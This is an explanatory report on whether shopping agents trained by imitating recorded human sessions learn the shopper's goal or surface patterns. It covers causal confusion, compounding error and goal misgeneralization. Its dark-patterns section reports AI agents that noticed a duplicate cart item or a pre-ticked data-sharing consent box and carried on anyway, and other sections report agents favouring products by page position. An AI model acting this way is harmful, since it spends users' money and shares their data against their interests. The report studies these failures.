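# What shopping agents learn when they imitate recorded human purchases: the shopper's goal or the pattern of clicks

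## Recorded shopping sessions as training data

A shopping agent is a program that buys things on a website on someone's behalf. Given a request, it reads the shop's pages, types searches, clicks on products and options, and places an order. Most shopping agents now run on a large language model, often trained on recordings of people shopping. The simplest form of this training is behavioural cloning, in which the model learns to predict what the person did at each step of the recording. Papers on web agents often call this supervised fine-tuning. Behavioural cloning is a type of imitation learning, which *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines as acquiring a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents.

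Shoppers usually want something, and most of their clicks help them get it, so a model that predicts the clicks well may have learned to find what the shopper wanted. But it may instead have learned a surface pattern, such as choosing the first search result. A surface pattern is a regularity in the clicks that a model can reproduce without using the shopper's goal. The two kinds of learning can produce similar predictions on the recordings but lead to different purchases once the shop changes.

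### What a recording contains

A trajectory records one shopping session as a sequence of steps, each consisting of a page, the actions available on it, and the action the shopper chose. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulated shop built from Amazon product listings, with few enough actions to list. On the search page, the shopper can only type a query. On a results page, the shopper can open a product, go to further pages of results, or return to the search. On an item page, the shopper can also choose options such as size and colour, read the product description, or buy the product, which ends the session.

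One person in the WebShop study had the task of finding white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that were easy to install. The trajectory has eight steps:

| Step | Page | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Type "66 inches in width and 66 inches in height white shades" |
| 2 | Results | Open a product from CALYX |
| 3 | Item | Go back to the search |
| 4 | Search | Type "66 x 66 blackout shades" |
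| 5 | Results | Open a product from Milin |
| 6 | Item | Choose the size 66"w x 66"h |
| 7 | Item | Choose the white, cordless blackout version |
| 8 | Item | Buy |

The purchase met every requirement. The first three steps were a false start, and the recording doesn't show why. Yao and colleagues suggest that the shopper entered the second query because sellers often abbreviate measurements, which is plausible but is their interpretation of the clicks.

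This trajectory is an instructed demonstration because the person worked from a written task, called the instruction. The instruction states all or part of the goal, which is the set of conditions a purchase must meet to be what the shopper wanted. In an organic session, someone shops for their own reasons, and nobody writes the goal down.

For *OPERA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked frequent Amazon customers to install a browser plugin and shop as usual for four weeks. The plugin recorded clicks, scrolls and typed text, along with the page where each happened, and yielded 692 sessions from 51 people. It also occasionally asked shoppers to explain an action, and the full dataset contains 604 explanations for 28,904 actions, or about one in fifty. To protect privacy, the plugin skipped checkout pages, so the researchers had to infer purchases from clicks on buttons such as "buy now".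 They used pauses and signs of a purchase to decide where one session ended and the next began. In the cleaned version of the data, about 21% of clicks concern reviews and about 6% concern buying. Some shoppers may have had no purchase in mind that day, but it is impossible to tell from the log.

An instructed demonstration comes with a goal that a researcher can check the purchase against, but the person has no use for the product, and Wang and colleagues object that such recordings lack the authenticity of real behaviour. In organic sessions, people shop for their own reasons, but the record doesn't include those reasons. They are also missing from larger collections, such as the benchmark of 31,865 real shopping sessions that *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) describes.

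### The cloning loss

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model predicts the recordings. For behavioural cloning this number, the loss, is

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(action | page, instruction)

θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model, and π_θ is the policy those numbers produce. Given a page and an instruction, the policy assigns a probability to each action the agent could take. The "action" in the formula is the one the person took, and the vertical bar means "given". The sign Σ adds up the terms for every step of every trajectory. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign turns the sum into a penalty. With natural logarithms, a recorded click adds about 0.11 to the penalty if the model assigned it a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training changes θ in small steps to reduce the total, which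 makes the recorded actions more probable.

Current systems add to this method but keep its core. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also gives the model the session's earlier pages and actions, and has it write out its reasoning before the action, so the loss covers both the reasoning and the action. Organic sessions have no instruction, so the model predicts from the page and the history alone.

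No term in the formula depends on whether the purchase was right. If the shopper in the example had bought shades of the wrong width, the eight steps would have entered the sum in the same way, and training would have made the wrong purchase more probable under that instruction. Such mistakes are realistic, since even the best human workers met every requirement on only about 60% of WebShop's test tasks. Researchers can remove failed trajectories before training, but this only changes which trajectories the agent imitates, and the loss is still a sum over predicted clicks.

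The formula includes the instruction as an input the model may use, but the instruction affects training only so far as it improves the prediction. When the page alone is enough to predict the next click, the loss does little to train the model to use the instruction. As Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out, the learner also receives only the action the expert selected, not the probabilities the expert might have assigned to the alternatives. A click on the Milin shades does not show whether the next product in the list would have done just as well.

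### Predicting the click and buying the right thing

A trained agent can be measured in two ways, and the results often diverge. Next-action accuracy is the share of recorded steps at which the model predicts exactly what the person did. Wang and colleagues count a click as correct only if the model names the same target, and a search only if the text is identical. The best of the four language models they tested, none of which was trained on the data, reached about 22%. Success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent's final result meets every stated requirement. In WebShop, a program compares the product's type, attributes, options and price with the task. Any item that meets all the requirements counts, even if the person who wrote the task had a different one in mind.

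Yang and colleagues analyse why the first measure can be a poor guide to the second. At most steps several actions would advance the task, but the recording contains one, so a valid alternative counts as an error. Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next, and can lead the agent to pages that no demonstrator visited. They prove a lower bound that brings the two effects together:

success rate ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

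H is the maximum number of steps, and M is the next-action accuracy on recorded pages. C measures how much more often the agent lands on some page than the demonstrators did, and η is the probability the agent gives to valid actions that differ from the recorded one. The bound assumes that every failure involves at least one invalid action and that the agent visits only pages in the recordings. With H = 10, C = 1 and η = 0, an accuracy of 95% guarantees a success rate of only 50%, and an accuracy of 90% gives no guarantee.

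On phone apps, where agents face the same kind of task, accuracy on recorded steps can differ widely from success at whole tasks. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on recorded steps and on AndroidWorld, a test in which the agent operates working apps. Two of the models predicted 56.7% and 54.5% of the recorded steps correctly, but the first completed 13% of the AndroidWorld tasks and the second 52%. Across all six, step accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in success (R² = 0.48). Yang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on recorded steps raised a small model's step accuracy from 36.4% to 45.7% on one benchmark, while its success on AndroidWorld rose from 3.5% to 5.2%. *UI-S1* (2025) also describes models trained offline that do well on single steps but struggle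 to finish whole tasks.

*OpenCUA* (2025), by contrast, reports a strong positive relation between step accuracy and task success for agents limited to 15 steps. Its benchmark accepts several correct actions at a step, which removes part of the problem that Yang and colleagues identify, and the short limit leaves agents less room to recover from a mistake. Recovery matters, as the model in *UItron* (2025) scored higher when it could act freely than when every departure from the recording counted as failure. Next-action accuracy therefore carries information about competence, but it is weak evidence that an agent pursues the goal, since an agent can score well without pursuing it and can also pursue it but score badly.

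Reinforcement learning trains the agent on scores for its own attempts instead of on recorded actions, making the actions that led to high scores more probable. Where a program can check the purchase against the instruction, the score can measure whether the two match, which the cloning loss does not.

### One hundred sessions, two rules

An invented example shows how recordings can fail to separate the shopper's goal from a surface pattern. In each of 100 sessions, the results page has five listings, and exactly one matches what the shopper wants. In 90 sessions, the match is listed first and the shopper clicks it. In the other 10, it is lower down. Five of those shoppers look until they find the match and click it, and the other five impatiently click the first listing.

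The rule "click the first listing" correctly predicts the 90 easy sessions and the five impatient ones, 95 in all. The rule "click the match" correctly predicts the 90 easy sessions and the five patient ones, also 95. The two rules also have the same cloning loss, about 26.8, if each assigns 95% probability to its predicted listing and divides the rest equally among the other four. More sessions in the same proportions would not break the tie.

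A flexible model can fit better than either. It can click the first listing whenever that is the match, and otherwise split its probability evenly between the first listing and the match. Its loss is about 6.9, the lowest possible on these data, and it gets there by reproducing the shoppers' impatience along with their aim. Now suppose the shop shuffles the five listings at random:

| Policy | Recorded clicks predicted, of 100 | Right purchases in the recorded order | Right purchases after shuffling |
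|---|---|---|---|
| Click the first listing | 95 | 90 | about 20 |
| Click the match | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Copy the mixture | 95 on average | 95 on average | about 60 |

After the shuffle, the match is first only one time in five, so the first rule succeeds 20% of the time. The mixture buys correctly in those cases and in half of the remaining 80%. The policies' success rates already differ slightly before the shuffle, but calculating them requires knowing which listing was the match, and nobody knows that for organic sessions.

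The tie depends on the ten hard sessions. If seven of those ten shoppers had found the match, the second rule would have predicted 97 clicks and the first 93, and the data would have favoured the goal as the explanation. Hard sessions are rare in real shops because a decent search engine puts suitable products near the top.

### Tests that separate the two

The example suggests testing a trained agent by changing something that the goal and the surface pattern do not share, and watching which one the behaviour follows. The most direct change is to the instruction. If the page stays the same and the request switches from white shades to grey ones, an agent that pursues the goal must click differently, but one that relies on page position will not. Reordering the listings instead keeps the right product the same and changes only its position. New products show whether the agent's clicks depend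 on particular names or brands seen in training, and a new site shows whether they depend on page layout. All of these changes create a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets in use.

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. The researchers can shuffle the products and change their prices, ratings and labels. The agents were general language models working from a prompt and were not trained to imitate shopping sessions, so the results illustrate how to test an agent but don't show the effect of such training. When the instruction named a budget, colour or brand that only one product met, the newest models of the time made almost no errors. When it asked only for a good product, position had a large effect. Moving a product from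 the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds against any given rival by about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. An agent can therefore favour the top row and still follow a stated requirement, so a test of whether it pursues the shopper's goal needs instructions that only one product satisfies.

The individual clicks also need to be examined. Buecheler and colleagues warn that if an agent strongly prefers whichever of two options comes first, and is tested equally often in both orders, it chooses each product half the time, so on average it looks indifferent between them.

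### Wrong goal or missing skill

An agent that fails one of these tests may have learned the wrong goal, or it may lack the skill to achieve the right one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the former in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still crossed the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem. A few more patient shoppers would help in a similar way in the example above.

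That agent learned from rewards, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any learning method. It also adds a condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, at least after a little tuning. One agent in the paper learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it had the skill to follow but the wrong goal, and it collected penalties. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck because it lacked the skill to cope. In another case, a language model was given ten example dialogues in which the computer asked for two unknown values before solving a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned from the examples to ask a question first.

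Researchers are still studying which goal a system learns when several fit its training equally well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze-running agents in over 100 different ways to seek objects of a certain shape and colour, then offered them pairs of objects in more than 250 new environments. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second. These were small networks trained on rewards, so applying the results to shopping agents trained by imitation is a guess, but being first on the page looks like the sort of conspicuous feature that such an agent would learn to follow.

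A shopping agent can fail because it lacks skill or because it has the wrong goal, and the two failures need different repairs. Better skills help an agent that is trying to buy the right product, but they can make things worse if its goal is wrong, which is the reason *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives for distinguishing the two. The success rate alone can't distinguish them. With five shuffled listings, an agent that always clicks the first buys the right product 20% of the time, and so does one that clicks at random because it can't read the page. Their clicks differ, however, because the random agent spreads its choices over all five positions. On an unfamiliar site, an agent might search for the right shades, open them and then miss the size menu. A researcher can then apply the condition of Shah and colleagues by giving the agent brief practice with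 the menus and checking whether it buys the shades in the instruction or whatever is listed first.

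## The view that imitation copies the surface of behaviour

On this view, behavioural cloning teaches a shopping agent the patterns in people's clicks but not the purpose behind them. Most of the evidence comes from driving, video games and robotics, where researchers can often tell which features of a scene a clone (an agent trained by behavioural cloning) relies on. Clones in these fields have predicted a demonstrator's actions almost perfectly and then failed when acting alone. They could fail in similar ways on a shop's pages.

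### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two neural networks that learn to drive by imitating a person. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well in training, but only the network with the covered dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network that sees it has learned to brake when the light is on. This rule works in the recordings, but when the network drives alone, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it gets no signal to start braking.

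Causal confusion is reliance on a feature that accompanied the demonstrator's actions but did not cause them. For example, a driver brakes because a pedestrian is in the road, but a network trained to imitate the driver may rely on the brake light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. Testing the network on recordings held back from training doesn't expose the mistake, because the same features vary together there too. The correlation breaks only when the network starts choosing the actions. Cloning estimates p(action | features), the probability of an action when certain features are present. Robust imitation requires p(action | do(features)), the probability of the action if someone set those features by hand. Switching on the brake light by hand would not make a person brake, but ordinary recordings don't include that experiment.

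De Haan and colleagues ran their own experiments on two simulated control problems and three Atari games. They trained the same kind of network on the same demonstrations in two versions of each task. One version also showed the network the demonstrator's previous action, as an extra number in the simulations or a small symbol on the screen in the games. The other version replaced the number with random noise or left out the symbol. All the clones predicted held-back demonstrations with almost no error. As the number of demonstrations grew, the clones that didn't see the previous action scored close to the demonstrator, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action predicted the demonstrator better than the other clone but played worse.

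The paper also reproduces another group's results from a driving simulation based on the video game GTA V. A clone that received the car's past positions predicted held-back driving better than one that did not (its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.83 against 0.99). But it drove worse, covering about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4. When past positions account for most of what the driver does next, training does little to make the network use its view of the road.

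The paper's remedy is to train one network that can run on any subset of its inputs. The researchers then choose a subset, either by trying different ones in the game and keeping the one that scores highest, or by asking an expert what they would have done in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. Both the scores and the expert's answers come from outside the original recordings. In the two simulations, scores from a few tens of attempts were enough to identify the true causes. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the symbol. However, the researchers had planted the misleading feature themselves, and they tested the remedy only in these fairly simple settings.

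Robotics researchers still run into causal confusion with newer methods. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a person teaches a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The team found that existing methods, including ones built on pretrained vision-language models, could lead the robot to focus on the bowl and then fail when the bowl was gone. Shopping agents also usually start from a pretrained model, and its general knowledge may not prevent such mistakes.

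Shop pages contain many equivalents of the brake light because they display the results of the shopper's earlier clicks. Suppose a shopper selects the size 66 by 66 inches, the page highlights it, and the shopper clicks "buy". Across thousands of sessions, a highlighted size will nearly always precede a purchase. A clone could learn to buy whenever a size is highlighted, without comparing that size with the instruction. Such a clone would buy the default size in a shop that preselects one. Testing it on held-back sessions from the original shop would not reveal this problem.

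Position on the results page fits the theory of causal confusion less well. In the earlier example of 100 sessions, the patient shoppers clicked the first listing only when it was the match, so its position coincided with their clicks but didn't cause them. The five impatient shoppers clicked it because it was first. A clone that follows position in those five sessions has identified the cause correctly but still buys the wrong product. Causal confusion therefore explains only some surface copying, since a clone can also accurately copy people who take shortcuts.

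### Repeating the previous action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, study a common form of causal confusion that they call the copycat problem. For example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes at every time step, then accelerates when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action predicts every step correctly except the one where the light changes. If that policy drove the car, it would keep braking and never leave the junction. Wen, Lin and colleagues expect the problem to arise when a demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can recover the earlier actions from its inputs.

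The experiment used six simulated robots and gave each clone the two most recent observations. A separate small network then learned to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. Its error was lower on the clones' behaviour than on the expert's in all six tasks. For a simulated humanoid, the error fell from about 0.69 on the expert to 0.02 on the clone. The clones were more repetitive than the expert they imitated, and those with the largest increase in predictability tended to score worst. A walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some clones of a running robot never set off.

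Their solution trains a second network to recover the previous action from the clone's internal summary of what it has seen, and trains the clone to make this difficult. The second network also receives the correct next action, so training does not push the clone to discard information that the two actions share. The method improved performance substantially without new demonstrations or practice, but the researchers had to know in advance that the previous action was the misleading input.

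Language-model agents often receive their earlier actions as text, so they do not have to infer them. The correlation between successive clicks varies by session. Suppose a shopper presses "next page" ten times and then opens a suitable product. Repeating the previous action correctly predicts nine of the ten clicks after the first. It misses only the click that opens the product, which is the one that depends on what the shopper wants. The cloning loss gives that click no more weight than the others. An agent that learned to repeat its previous action would page through the results until it ran out of steps.

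Short instructed demonstrations give an agent less scope to rely on previous actions. In the eight-step search for white shades, no action was the same as the one before it. The type of action was still fairly predictable, since a shopper who has just chosen a size and a colour is likely to buy. The WebShop experiment, discussed later, compares agents with and without history. A researcher could also apply Wen and colleagues' test to shopping by predicting clicks from earlier clicks alone, without the page or the instruction, and comparing the error on human sessions with the error on the agent's. If the agent's clicks were more predictable, that would be a reason to suspect it of relying on earlier clicks, though it might also be more predictable because it makes fewer false starts.

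Agents that operate desktop software sometimes get stuck in this way. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) lists four recurring types of failure, including fixation (repeating an ineffective action) and stopping before the task is complete. Both resemble copying a routine without checking its result, but the paper did not test whether the previous action caused either failure.

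### Errors that compound

Even a clone that relies on the right features makes occasional mistakes. On the unfamiliar pages these can lead to, it has no recorded action to imitate, so it becomes more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Their bound is

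J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a session of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The clone is π and the demonstrator is π*. The error rate ε is the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator in a situation the demonstrator encountered. The square appears because the clone can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and that mistake can add cost on up to T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this worst case can occur.

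With an error rate of 2% and independent mistakes, about 80% of 11-step sessions contain no error (0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.80). The cost of the remaining sessions depends on whether the agent recovers:

| Steps | Sessions without error | Wrong steps per session if the agent recovers at once | Wrong steps per session if it never recovers | Extra cost allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 80% | 0.22 | 1.24 | 2.42 |
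| 22 | 64% | 0.44 | 4.42 | 9.68 |

Doubling the length doubles the number of wrong steps when the agent recovers immediately, and multiplies it by about 3.6 when the agent never recovers.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts by training an ordinary clone and letting it act for itself. The expert then states what they would have done in each situation the clone reached. These answers are added to the training data, a new clone is trained on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The extra loss then falls to about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learners themselves reach, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. In a shop, opening the wrong product may add two clicks,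 but buying it can make the whole task fail.

In experiments, the additional answers helped the clone recover from its mistakes. In a kart-racing game, more laps by the human expert did not improve the ordinary clone, because the laps were all similar and included no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the demonstrations contained no example of getting unstuck. Clones trained with the iterative methods learned to get unstuck because their mistakes brought them to those spots during training.

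DAgger is hard to apply to organic sessions because the shopper would have to say what they would have clicked on pages they never saw, and nobody else can reliably answer for them. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* avoids the need for a human expert when the task is explicit. The trained agent takes 1 to 20 steps, then the same model continues with written hints drawn from earlier successes and failures. The continuation becomes training data if a program confirms that the task was completed and a second model finds no fault with the attempt. This raised three models' success rates on a desktop-task test from just over 30% to more than 50%. Imitating only successful expert trajectories had left a large gap in what these agents could do, but the new method also used a check of the result, which clicks alone do not provide.

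### When longer tasks are no harder

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for cloning as people now practise it. Earlier analyses counted wrong predictions, whereas current systems minimise the logarithmic loss given earlier in this report. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

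shortfall in score ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The shortfall is how far the clone's expected score falls below the demonstrator's. R is the range of possible total scores, n is the number of recorded sessions, and |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. Session length is not an explicit term in the bound. If the score builds up at every step, R grows with session length, so the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length but not to its square. If the score depends only on whether the final purchase was right, R is 1 and the bound doesn't grow with session length.

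The proof considers whole sessions instead of single steps. Until the clone first departs from the demonstrator's choices, it sees only pages that the demonstrator would also have seen, so the demonstrator's sessions can be used to estimate the probability that it ever departs. The clone can lose at most R by departing. With enough recordings, the probability of a departure stays small however long the session is. The 2% in the table must therefore fall as sessions get longer, since otherwise almost every long session would contain a mistake. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with scores adjusted for length, the clone's shortfall did not increase in longer runs.

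The result holds only if the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and can represent the demonstrator's policy. Without shared parameters, the quadratic growth can return. If the demonstrator chooses partly at random, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many sessions. Shoppers probably fall into this harder case, since two people with the same request may choose differently. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, consulting the demonstrator during training cannot improve on this method in general. They still expect consultation to help in practice, for example when the model cannot represent the demonstrator's policy.

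That exception may be important for organic sessions. A shopper may reject a lamp because it doesn't match a sofa at home, and an agent that sees only the page and the click history cannot represent a policy that depends on the sofa. Even where its conditions hold, the theorem compares the clone with the demonstrator in the same environment, so it does not cover a shop that has reordered its listings, as in the earlier example.

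Compounding error is poor evidence about what the clone was trying to do. Mario may be stuck against a wall because the clone never saw how to get over it, and a shopping agent with the right goal can still press the wrong button 2% of the time. A researcher could tell a missing skill from a wrong goal by putting an agent that has drifted off course back on a familiar page and seeing whether it resumes the search for white shades.

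### Actions without reasons

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the surface view directly to web agents in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a study of dark patterns, which are deceptive designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. They built mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 such designs. They tested four general language models connected to a browser and two commercial computer-use agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. They used recordings to judge whether each agent avoided the trick, and its written reasoning to judge whether it had noticed the trick. In a second experiment, 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised a recording of Operator on the other eight.

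| Design | General models that avoided it | Commercial agents | People working alone who avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 0 of 4 | Both avoided it | 70% |
| Consent box ticked in advance | 0 of 4 | Both stopped to ask | 33% |
| Confusingly worded consent | 1 of 4 | Both stopped to ask | 45% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 0 of 4 | Both stopped to ask | 25% |
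| False urgency | 4 of 4 | Both avoided it | 100% |

No agent recognised more than six of the 16 designs, and most recognised three or four. They apparently avoided many of the others by accident. GPT-4o, for example, passed over an emotionally manipulative offer because it was choosing the first reasonably priced item. Agents also often noticed a problem but did not act on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw a duplicate item in the cart and checked out anyway. Both it and DeepSeek V3 noted a pre-ticked box for sharing information and left it ticked.

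Tang and colleagues partly blame training: "Agents inherit actions without reasons from human trajectories." A careful shopper may hesitate over an odd phrase or scroll down to the small print, but logs rarely record or explain such moments. An agent trained on the logs would learn to click through. This account of what recordings leave out is plausible and consistent with the scarcity of written explanations in *OPERA*.

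The experiment does not test that account. All six agents were finished products or general models, and the researchers did not vary their training. They did not compare an agent trained on human trajectories with one trained differently, or compare trajectories with and without reasons. Each agent's result on each design is also a single verdict on one task. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasoning is uncertain evidence too, because it may be a justification made up afterwards. Operator gave its reasons only when asked at the end.

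Tang and colleagues attribute the failures to "goal-driven optimization", meaning that agents put completing the instructed task ahead of protecting the user. An agent that leaves a consent box ticked because unticking it isn't part of the task is following its instruction, though too narrowly. But the instruction omits part of the shopper's goal, such as keeping personal data private. Tang and colleagues also blame training objectives that reward completion and seldom penalise unsafe shortcuts. Such objectives could produce the same behaviour without any imitation.

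The duplicate item is better evidence for surface copying, because a shopper who wants one item does not want two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected the difference but still continued with the usual steps to the checkout. However, 30% of people working alone also failed to avoid that trick, and two-thirds left the consent box ticked. An agent could have learned such behaviour from people or developed it in another way, and only a comparison of training methods could show which.

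### Position without purchase logs

The agents that Allouah and colleagues tested showed strong position effects without having been cloned from purchase logs, although a preference for products near the top of the page looks like something an agent would learn from human clicks. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner, where it was chosen 4.5% of the time, to either middle column of the top row made it about five times as likely to be chosen. Moving it to the top left corner produced only half that increase. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. The effects persisted when the agents received a plain list of product data with no page layout, so they did not come only from the way the models read images.

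Allouah and colleagues note that people, like the agents, favour prominent positions and respond to a platform's endorsements. Human text in the models' general training may have contributed to this behaviour. But a common habit learned from shoppers would not easily explain why the models preferred different columns, or why Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in its preview version and the top row in the official release.

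Later experiments also found position effects in general models. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as strongly biased choosers that may inherit and amplify human biases. According to the MIT Media Lab, this work covered 17 agents and more than 80,000 shopping experiments, and product order was among the main influences on the agents' choices. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position effects at the moment of choice occurred mainly when models used less reasoning effort. The size of the bias therefore depends partly on how the agent is configured, even if its training stays the same.

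A position bias in a cloned shopping agent therefore does not prove that cloning caused it, because the model may have had the bias before training on any shopping sessions. A fair test would measure the bias in the same model before and after training on the recordings, with the listings shuffled and the reasoning effort held constant. If the preference for the first listing grew, and grew more when the recordings contained more impatient shoppers, the clicks would be the likely cause.

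## The view that imitation can transfer the goal

The cloning loss rewards whatever predicts the clicks best, although it has no term for the right purchase. If the recordings are varied enough that no shortcut predicts the clicks as well as the instruction does, a model can only reach a low loss by using the instruction. On this view, surface copying comes from flaws in the data, and better data can fix it. A weaker version holds that a language model can already interpret shopping requests before it is trained on recorded sessions, and that the recordings only teach it how to use a shopping site.

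### Recordings that break the tie

In the earlier example of 100 sessions, "click the first listing" and "click the match" each predicted 95 clicks. Suppose a shop with a worse search engine lists the match first in only 30 sessions, and a tenth of the other 70 shoppers impatiently click the first listing anyway. "Click the first listing" then correctly predicts 37 clicks, the 30 in sessions where the match is first and the seven impatient ones. "Click the match" correctly predicts 93, missing only the seven impatient clicks. If each rule again gives its predicted listing a probability of 95%, the cloning loss is about 278 for the first rule and 35 for the second.

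This result depends on the shoppers' patience as well as the number of hard sessions. If half of the 70 shoppers had been impatient, as in the earlier example, the two rules would still have tied, each predicting 65 clicks. More hard sessions widen the gap between the rules only if most shoppers in those sessions pursue their goal.

A flexible model that copies the mixture of patient and impatient shoppers still has the lowest loss, about 23. When the match is not listed first, the model clicks the first listing a tenth of the time. After a random shuffle, it would buy the right product in about 92 of 100 sessions, compared with about 60 in the earlier example. Varied data can therefore make a clone follow the goal most of the time, but the clone also learns the demonstrators' remaining bad habits.

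Besides using position as a shortcut, a model can memorise which product goes with which results page and ignore the instruction, if each page appears in the recordings with only one instruction. To prevent this, the recordings need to include the same page with different instructions that led to different clicks.

### Variety that helps and variety that harms

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this argument on a robot arm in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They fine-tuned π0, a pretrained model, on demonstrations of two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. When they gave the robot the second task's instruction but filmed from the first task's position, it tended to carry out the first task. The camera position had always matched the task in training, so the model could predict the demonstrations without the instruction. The robot succeeded in only 20% of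 trials with new combinations of position and instruction. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success in the new combinations rose to 75%, and camera position no longer determined which task the robot performed.

The paper measures the strength of such a shortcut with normalised mutual information. This is 0 when the camera position gives no information about the task and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large sets of demonstrations that have no tasks or camera positions in common,

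normalised information = 4 / (D + 4)

D measures the variety within the sets by adding up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and camera positions in each set. The formula assumes that tasks and positions vary independently within a set. With one task and one position per set, D is 0 and the shortcut is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common positions per set, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so D is 8 and the value falls to one third. The paper also shows that overlap between the sets lowers the maximum possible value, which is why the third object helped.

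A similar shortcut could arise if every request recorded on one shopping site was for the cheapest product and every request on another was for the best-rated one. A clone could sort by price on the first site and by rating on the second without reading the request. Requests for a particular brand, recorded on both sites, would correspond to the third object.

More variety can also make the problem worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, and one model's success in new combinations fell to zero. By the same reasoning, recordings from ten shops would be no better than from two if each shop came with only one kind of request. Where the added variety did help, the simulated robots first stopped pursuing the wrong goal based on the camera position, and only later gained the skill to complete the right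 task.

### Does cloning only memorise?

Language-model researchers have debated the same question about imitation, which they call supervised fine-tuning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) argued that models trained this way tend to memorise their training data, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning find rules that carry over to new cases. One of its two tasks was GeneralPoints, a card game in which the model must combine the numbers on four cards into an expression that equals 24. The training prompts stated that the jack, queen and king all count as 10, and the test prompts stated that they count as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, V-IRL, the model followed directions through city streets, giving its moves as compass directions in training and as left or right turns in the test.

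The researchers also changed the model's visual input between training and testing. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it on routes in New York and tested it in cities around the world. For each comparison, they took two copies of a model that already had some fine-tuning and trained one further with cloning and the other with reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation.

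| Change in the test | Starting model | After more cloning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

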